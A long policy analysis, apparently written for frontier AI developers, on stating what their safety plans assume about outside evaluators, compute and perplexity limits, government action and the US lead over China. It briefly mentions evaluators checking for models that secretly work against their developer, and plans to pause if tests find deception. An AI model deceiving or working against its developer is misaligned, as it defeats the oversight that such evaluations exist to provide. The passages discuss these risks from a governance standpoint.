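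Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help its competitors. The same concern would apply in any scheme in which companies check each other, because the evidence that would best convince a competitor is often the evidence that would help it most. The competitor therefore has to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing that evidence. That may be good enough for a joint limit, since the other companies mainly need to know whether anyone has broken it.

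METR has given some reason to trust it as an evaluator. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR has also shown that one evaluator can work with several competitors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. A joint limit needs a similar arrangement so that every company faces the same test. The evaluator should report only whether each company is complying, because passing on the companies' training plans could itself raise antitrust concerns.

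Competitors would have less reason to trust Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

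OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access, because OpenAI decides what access to provide based on each assessment's needs. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

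Apollo's terms are fairly good on redactions, since OpenAI can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on staff interviews is more worrying, because Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo about a hidden training run, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

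Mowshowitz thinks both companies gave outside evaluators less than full access because they have intellectual property to hide and because admitting outsiders is expensive and annoying. That seems more likely than a plan to conceal wrongdoing, but a competitor can't easily tell which it is. The evaluators are also currently checking for other things. Apollo, for example, is looking for models that secretly work against their developer. A drafter shouldn't assume that evaluators would notice a breach of a training limit unless someone asks them to look for one.

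### What reports of training compute leave out

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to define. Evaluators can compare a company's report with its cloud bills and electricity use. The bills and electricity use show total compute but not how much went into one model, so evaluators also need the company's internal records.

Even an accurate report misses improvements in efficiency. If researchers twice find a way to halve the compute needed for a given result, they can train a model equivalent to one four times as large without exceeding the limit. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken as AI got better at AI research. Amodei has suggested also limiting how companies use AI to improve AI, but that use would be much harder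 to measure.

### What perplexity can show

Perplexity captures improvements in efficiency because it measures how well a trained model predicts text, regardless of how much compute the training took. But developers test on different data, as Pachocki acknowledged.

OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own private code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Anthropic can't repeat the test without seeing the code, and if OpenAI shared the code, it couldn't be sure that Anthropic hadn't trained on it. An evaluator with access to both companies' models could avoid this problem by testing them on its own secret text.

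There is some evidence that such comparisons would work. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 models on text more recent than any of their training data and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. Scores on web pages, code and other material were strongly correlated across the models. Anyone can download these models, but a closed developer would have to give the evaluator access to its base model, meaning the model before further training to reason or follow instructions.

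In the same study, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent). This suggests that a perplexity limit would still allow a gain of about 14 points over two years, instead of 27.

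Ivanov isn't sure that this result applies to closed models. Companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover, so they might well progress faster than these figures suggest. Even so, a limit that halved the rate of progress would be worth having.

A company could also cheat by making its model's score understate the model's capability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. An evaluator who could inspect the training would probably notice something this crude, but a competitor who saw only the score would not.

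Even an honestly reported perplexity score doesn't show how dangerous a model is. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at scores below 0.8, but it hadn't been obvious in advance that they would appear there. A perplexity limit therefore needs to be accompanied by separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

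### Questions the plan should answer

The right-hand column gives possible answers for Company A.

| Question | Company A's answer |
|---|---|
| Do we need an agreement on pace, or would a safety standard be enough? | We need six months, so a standard alone may not be enough |
| Who has said that the agreement is lawful? | Nobody yet. We have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter |
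| Who could still sue us or fine us? | US states, customers, smaller rivals and the European Commission |
| What do we do if our lawyers say no? | We offer B and C a common safety standard and slow down alone for one month |
| What exactly counts as a breach? | A training run that uses more compute than the company's largest so far |
| What would that definition miss? | More efficient training, so evaluators also test new base models on a secret text |
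| Who checks, and who pays them? | Government inspectors or, if there are none, one nonprofit for all three companies, paid from a joint fund |
| Can they see everything they need to? | They can see total computing use and all internal models. B hasn't agreed to this yet |
| What can they tell the other companies? | Only whether each company is complying. No company can redact that answer |
| How long could a breach stay hidden? | About a month, because the evaluators check every two weeks and need time to investigate |

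## Stating what governments are assumed to do

Company A wants government inspectors to check the limit on training, but it hasn't specified which agency would send them or where the agency would find the staff. Many plans are vaguer and mention only "government" or "regulation". A plan can assume that the government will stay out, regulate all developers, work closely with them, or take over development as it nears superintelligence. The times in the table are rough guesses.

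| The government | Authority needed | Staff needed | Time needed | Signs that it is on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | None, but every branch and every state must hold back | None | None | Bills fail, and officials do nothing new after a serious incident |
| Regulates every developer | A law that lets an agency block training and release | Testers and inspectors for each company | Two years or more | A bill the president supports, a budget, job advertisements |
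| Works with developers | Mostly existing powers and contracts | Technical experts with security clearances | Months for testing, years for secure data centres | Signed agreements with a named agency |
| Takes over | An act of Congress or the owners' consent | Hundreds of researchers willing to stay | A year or more, perhaps less in an emergency | Government shares or board seats, a secure site under construction |

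If a plan moves from one row to another, for example from cooperation now to a takeover later, it should state the event that triggers the change.

### When a plan assumes no interference

A plan that never mentions government assumes by default that the president, Congress and all 50 states will hold back, even after an accident. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

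A federal government that dislikes AI regulation may still intervene to stop states from regulating. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state Senate, but its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, intends to reintroduce it. A developer that expects states not to regulate it may therefore be relying on the White House to stop them.

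If a developer's plan assumes the government will stay out, the developer can't count on government help to protect its model weights. It therefore can't also claim that the weights are secure against the best-resourced state hackers. RAND thought that level of security would probably require help from the national security community.

### Rules for every developer

Regulation appeals to a cautious developer because it also binds careless competitors, and obeying it raises no antitrust problem. Amodei proposed five principles for a US federal law on 30 November 2026. The middle column below is based on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and the last column adds what a government would need to apply each principle.

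| Principle | What the law would require | What the government would have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents | Tell a good assessment from a bad one |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed third parties test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Block a release, a training run or internal use |
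| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders access close to an employee's, much as banks do for their supervisors | Approve the evaluators and act on their reports |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model can't help advance the next frontier models, except through safety work | Extend the wait, and detect forbidden use inside a company |
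| Pacing | No training or deployment above a capability threshold without matching progress in safety | Set the thresholds and measure both capability and safety |

Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the law. He gives no values for the thresholds and suggests that a qualified agency set them, such as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing body. Anthropic already has a much shorter waiting period of its own.

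CAISSI is far from able to do this. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each employee costs $300,000, an invented but plausible figure, that budget pays for 33 people. That is fewer than seven for each of the five companies on most lists of frontier developers, with nobody left to set thresholds. A plan that depends on this agency should therefore have a separate entry for the agency's budget.

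Developers' proposals tend to leave the difficult details to government. OpenAI published a legislative proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than how risk would be measured or who would assess it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text.

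Critics also doubt that Amodei's principles would be enough. Mowshowitz doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. Their objection seems right about the pacing principle in particular, since an agency would have to measure progress in safety and no accepted measure exists. The waiting period is easier to apply because an inspector mainly needs to check dates and the company's usage records.

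Developers' expectations of government can change quickly. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block a model's deployment. By November, he also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use. If a plan written in June had assumed regulation, it would have relied on a law that Amodei soon considered too weak. So the entry should list the powers the plan needs, and the developer should review the list whenever it revises the plan.

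The entry should also include the developer's lobbying. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay, but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Anthropic's answer would be a good signpost, because readers would learn a lot about a company's plan if the company opposed the law the plan depends on.

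### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter from July, makes a more modest request, that the US support an international effort to develop technical and governmental tools for pacing. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wanted these tools because the world may need the option to gain time once AI automates AI research.

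The request is incomplete as a statement of dependence because it names no agency and sets no date. Having the tools for pacing also doesn't ensure that anyone will use them, so a plan that relies on pacing needs one entry for whoever builds the tools and another for whoever decides to slow down. Building the tools may be mostly technical, but deciding to slow down requires a president or Congress willing to accept the downsides.

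John Schulman of Thinking Machines, the first name on the list, said he would also like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. Companies can do much of this work alone. For example, a developer could publish a method for showing inspectors how much of its computing power goes into each model. A company whose leaders signed the letter should therefore be able to say what it has built since July.

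### The prospects for a binding law

President Trump has said that he doesn't want to slow AI. In September he posted that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

That same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to another Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its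 agreements with outside evaluators as a way of fulfilling it. A plan should still treat it as a promise by competitors rather than regulation, because any of them could stop complying without penalty.

The new Congress makes a federal AI law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the midterm elections. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would then need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a plan that assumes strong federal regulation before then also assumes that he will change his mind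 or that many Republicans will vote against him.

In July 2025, Senate Republicans joined Democrats in a 99 to 1 vote to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that vote left power with the states, and a vote to give a federal agency power over the leading AI companies would be much harder to win.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is also weaker than Amodei's principles. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, none of which limits the speed of AI development. The bill's Democratic sponsor said in November that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but she hadn't published the new text by the end of the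 month.

US states have legislated ahead of the federal government. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Amodei calls all three transparency legislation, though their details differ. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. A plan can rely on such laws to make competitors disclose their procedures and report accidents, but not to stop a competitor's training run.

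Federal officials have tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Congress has not passed a law overriding them, but a plan that depends on a state law should allow for a legal challenge to it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, calling that "a lifetime in AI".

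### Britain's proposal to the G20

The British government takes the opposite view to Trump's. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

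Almost any government could accept these aims without changing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute has promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and whether they contain measurable requirements will show how serious the proposal is. Britain has the staff to write such requirements. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

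Time is a bigger problem, because Burnham wants leaders to sign in November 2027 and has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). G20 declarations have no legal force of their own, so each country would still have to pass laws after signing.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Because the G20 works by consensus, British legislation may end up waiting for Trump's agreement. A developer that assumes British regulation should write down this chain of dependence, because its partial reliance on the US government is easy to miss.

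### Working with the government

Government cooperation is the easiest assumption to justify because some already exists. Bullock describes a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency (NSA), to evaluate frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. The White House ordered it after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic also works with CAISSI and the British institute on testing.

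A plan may depend on governments for much more than testing. Protecting weights against a hostile state could require warnings from intelligence agencies, security clearances for staff and specially built data centres. Testing a model for two weeks does not commit an agency to any of this, so the plan should list each kind of help separately.

The government can also act against a developer it works with. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of its models, which the department was using on classified systems. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its business with defence contractors, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president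 direct industry for national defence. Amodei publicly pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that its models are essential to it.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure. The dispute evidently didn't end all cooperation, since Anthropic was working with CAISI by November. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if Anthropic's plan needs the NSA's help to protect its weights, it depends on a department that had recently called the company a risk. An entry on partnership should therefore cover what the government may want in return and which demands the developer would refuse.

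The entry below is for Company A's inspectors. It counts as partnership because the three companies would invite them in.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The director of CAISSI |
| What they must do | Sign inspection agreements with A, B and C, and place two inspectors in each company with access to its computing records |
| By when | Sign by 15 February 2027, with inspectors in place by 1 April |
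| How likely, and why | 50 percent if B and C sign the limit. Inspection by consent probably needs no new law, but the agency has little money and the president opposes slowing AI. |
| How we would notice a failure | No signed agreement on 15 February, or no named inspectors by 1 March |
| What we are doing about it | We have sent the agency a draft agreement and offered to pay for office space and equipment |
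| What we will do otherwise | We ask one nonprofit to inspect all three companies, paid from a joint fund |

A sceptical reader may find 50 percent much too high, since the inspectors would be verifying a slowdown that the White House doesn't want. If the figure is 20 percent instead, the overall chance of a safe outcome falls from 58 to about 53 percent. Six inspectors for six months would cost about $900,000 at the salary assumed earlier, or 9 percent of CAISSI's yearly budget, so political permission is probably harder to get than the money.

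### If the government takes over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI development in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. He thought the companies might formally stay private and work with the government as Lockheed Martin does with the Defense Department, while their core researchers moved to a secure site.

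Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a government was less likely to take over AI developers outright than gradually. In their account, the government adds controls, such as security rules, oversight of operations or a share in ownership, as its security concerns grow. A developer could lose most of its freedom this way without the government taking over on any particular day. If a plan treats takeover as a single event, its provisions for takeover might therefore never take effect. A better plan would name the decisions that matter, such as who can start a training run, and track who makes them.

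Forecasters disagree about whether a government takeover would help. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered merging all Western development into one project. This would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. Its effect on security was unclear, because one project is easier to defend but a more tempting target. They concluded that centralising would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A plan that relies on a government takeover for safety needs to explain how that power would be checked, for example by stating which courts or legislators could overrule the project's leaders.

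Events have so far fitted the gradual version better. In late 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, but by early December 2026 the leading developers were still separate companies, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. The government has gained influence in other ways. It took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that an official would consider compulsion. Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, so his forecast could still prove right.

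A forced takeover would face serious legal obstacles. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Bullock calls Anthropic a "trillion-dollar company", so Congress would probably have to appropriate an enormous sum to buy it. The company's consent would avoid both problems, and a company might consent if it were short of money or afraid of its own model.

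If a developer's plan assumes that the government will take over its project, the developer may no longer make the decisions the plan describes after that point. For example, the developer might promise, "we will pause if our tests find deception". Once officials run the project, the company's board can't keep that promise, and its published framework may not bind anyone. A reader can check for this problem by replacing "we" with "the government's project director" in every promise that applies after the takeover. If there is no reason to believe the new sentence, the plan depends on the government in a way it doesn't state.

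A developer can reduce the problem a little by negotiating terms in advance, such as keeping its safety team and outside evaluators in place. It should also give less precise estimates for the period after it loses control. If Company A thinks a takeover is 20 percent likely, its estimate of a 58 percent chance of a safe outcome applies only if there is no takeover. If the chance after a takeover could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, the overall chance is between 52 and 62 percent.

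### Waiting for visible danger

People who assume that a government will act usually reason that governments respond once a danger is visible. Some evidence supports this. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the US policy debate after Mythos, and the executive order followed by June. Burnham made his announcement days after a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had used AI tools.

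The evidence of delay is at least as strong. In June, Amodei worried that the early government actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus in Congress was hard to reach, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December.

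Governments' fast responses were weak. An executive order can create a voluntary programme within weeks, but a power to block models needs legislation, money and staff. The responses also tended to match the danger people had just seen. After Mythos demonstrated cyber capabilities, the government set up a programme to test for them, which does little for a safety plan that needs rules against loss of control.

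Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a public warning before it needs help, a 60 percent chance that the government then acts in time, and a 25 percent chance that this action binds every developer. The chance of some timely action is 42 percent, but the chance of a timely rule that binds every developer is only about 10 percent. If the developer's plan depends on such a rule, using the chance of any government action would make its estimate about four times too high.

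Another drawback of relying on visible danger is that if a developer's safeguards work well, there may be no accident to alarm anyone, and the warning will have to come from a careless competitor's accident or will come too late. A developer can make danger visible without an accident by publishing worrying test results and letting evaluators report what they see inside the company. The British institute's letter to Burnham worked partly this way. The institute warned, with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and Burnham built his G20 proposal around the letter. If a plan depends on a government responding to evidence, it should specify what evidence the developer will give to which official, and when.

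## Stating the assumption that democracies will stay ahead

Several American developers deal with foreign rivals by assuming they will stay behind. Under this strategy, democracies would build the most capable AI first, use their lead to set the terms on which other countries get it, and give up part of the lead to work on safety. Outside the United States, only China has developers close to the frontier, so in practice the strategy is about China.

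Amodei gave the best-known version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente" strategy, after the diplomatic term for an understanding between states. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even the adversaries would gain more by accepting the offer than by competing.

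This version was mainly about power. Aschenbrenner had linked the lead to safety four months earlier, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that two sides in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of losing, while a side with a healthy lead could give up part of it to make AI safe. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2026, describing the lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully.

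OpenAI has mostly stressed staying ahead. In July 2024, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, and he called for better security and more infrastructure. In March 2025, the company told the US government that America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents the strategy as two scenarios. In one, the US government closes the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Democracies then set the rules for AI and have more leverage to get China to cooperate on safety. In the other, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies in both countries to release models with less testing.

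Written as dependences, the strategy has at least five premises:

| Premise | Whose action it depends on | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies are ahead | Chinese developers | The size of the lead, for which capability, and how the developer measured it |
| The lead is long enough | Chinese developers | How many months of safety work the plan needs, and how much lead would remain afterwards |
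| Export controls and security preserve it | The US and allied governments, chipmakers, cloud companies | Which controls, and for how long |
| The leaders spend it on safety | Every leading American company, or a regulator | How many months they would spend, and who decides |
| Rivals neither steal the models nor sabotage the work | The Chinese government | How well the developer can defend itself, and what it would do after an attack |

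A sixth premise, which is easy to miss, is that it will be safer for a less careful rival to get very powerful AI later. In Anthropic's better scenario, China still gets models like America's best in 2029 or 2030. The strategy therefore only delays this, and a plan has to explain what will make it safer by then.

### How far behind China is

The most common way to measure the American lead is to find how long ago an American model was as good as China's best model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months this way, according to a December 2026 review of the estimates by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, who put the lead at six to nine months.

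These comparisons use released models. American companies often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead to account for this, which would make the lead nine months, but its headline estimate is still six to seven.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, starts from computing power instead. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. From how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage gives the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then subtracts 6.5 months for distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. The result is close to Epoch's, but there is little evidence on how much distillation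 helps, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Distillation is one way for a follower to benefit from a leader. Chinese labs can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price, or hear which research ideas worked. A ChinaTalk article calls all this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

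A plan that addresses the risk from criminals as well as states also needs an estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones, because anyone can download an open model as soon as it is released. In late 2025, Epoch put the gap at about three months on average, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both estimates are now a year old.

Anthropic's own estimate is vaguer. In May it wrote that American systems were "at least several months ahead", and by July it was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

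A single average can also mislead because the lead varies by capability. China seems to be closest to the United States in AI that writes software on its own, which is also the ability most useful for automating AI research. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, by how much, and for how long. If a plan sets aside time for safety work just before AI research becomes automated, it depends on the lead in coding, which is probably shorter than seven months.

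### What seven months can buy

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, measured in months of progress at full speed. If it slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the follower catches up after 14 months. If the follower instead slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month every month, and catching up takes 28 months.

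The last column below shows how many extra months the leader has gained for safety by reaching the meeting point later than it would have at full speed.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until they meet | Extra months for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 28 | 7 |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |

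A seven-month lead gives the leader exactly seven extra months if the follower never slows, however the leader spreads them out. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require the United States to have a longer lead, a follower that also slows down, or an agreement with China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his own argument that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk.

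ChinaTalk's estimate gives a rough check on the 28 months. If China would be 14 months behind on its own, and the leader loses half a month of its lead every month, China would need 28 months to catch up on its own. But Chinese labs would keep what they have already copied, so the true figure is probably between 14 and 28 months. The author concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

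The amount of copying also affects how risky pacing would be. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. If copying is that important, Chinese labs would slow down considerably when American labs did, and pacing would be less risky than Amodei suggests. A developer shouldn't argue for export controls by assuming that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, and then argue against slowing down by assuming that Chinese labs would race ahead without those models. *America First* points out that this dependence is hard to measure, since Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use.

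How much of the lead is lost also depends on how the leader slows down. If sixteen times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three. By that estimate, American labs that moved half their computing power to safety research would lose about three months of their lead once, not every month. Holding finished models back before release may reduce the lead even less. If American labs wait an extra six months, Chinese labs also lose about six months of new models to learn from. But a release delay doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow inside the company, so it does little about dangers that arise during training or internal use.

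In Company A's case, the limit on training from April to September 2027 might halve American progress for six months. That would shorten a seven-month lead by three months if China continued at full speed, or by one and a half months if China slowed to three-quarters speed. The plan could therefore include this limit, but probably not three more like it.

### What keeps the lead in place

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The evidence that China is short of chips is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese labs have also complained about the shortage.

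However, there are ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was possible because US law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

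Companies can restrict distillation themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Anthropic's models through foreign accounts, and when a model writes software, customers need to see the code and most of the steps the model takes. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models that largely targeted software engineering.

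Even perfect enforcement might not produce the lead Anthropic hopes for. ChinaTalk estimates a lead of 13 to 14 months without any drafting, near the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. If each doubling of the advantage in computing power adds three and a quarter months, a 24-month lead would need an advantage of about 170 times, compared with 16 times now. Automated research could widen the lead in ways this calculation leaves out, but a plan that relies on two years should explain what would produce the second year.

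The controls also depend on President Trump, who has treated chips as part of a wider trade relationship with China. He has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, although China has bought few. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, warns that China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, and that American data centres need many Chinese components. A developer that assumes export controls will stay in place is therefore also assuming that they will survive the next trade dispute.

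### Who would spend the lead

The seven-month lead over China is held by the United States as a whole, so no single company can use it to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped for seven months, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The strategy therefore works only if all the leading American companies slow down together, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only while it has a clear lead over all its competitors, including the American ones.

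The government may not want to use the lead for safety either. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" and objects to slowing down because it would let China catch up. Even the strategy's supporters tend to describe the lead as something to maximise. Amodei wants it "as large as possible", as NDTV reports, and Anthropic describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. Anthropic doesn't say how many months of the 12-to-24-month lead it hopes for would go to safety. If the contest never ends, there will always be a reason to put off using the lead for safety.

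A developer could fix this by stating a time budget for safety. For example, it could write that it supports spending four months of a seven-month lead on safety before AI research becomes fully automated, keeping three in reserve. Readers could then tell whether a longer lead would make the company more cautious. If the lead grew to 12 months and the budget stayed at four, none of the extra five months would go to safety.

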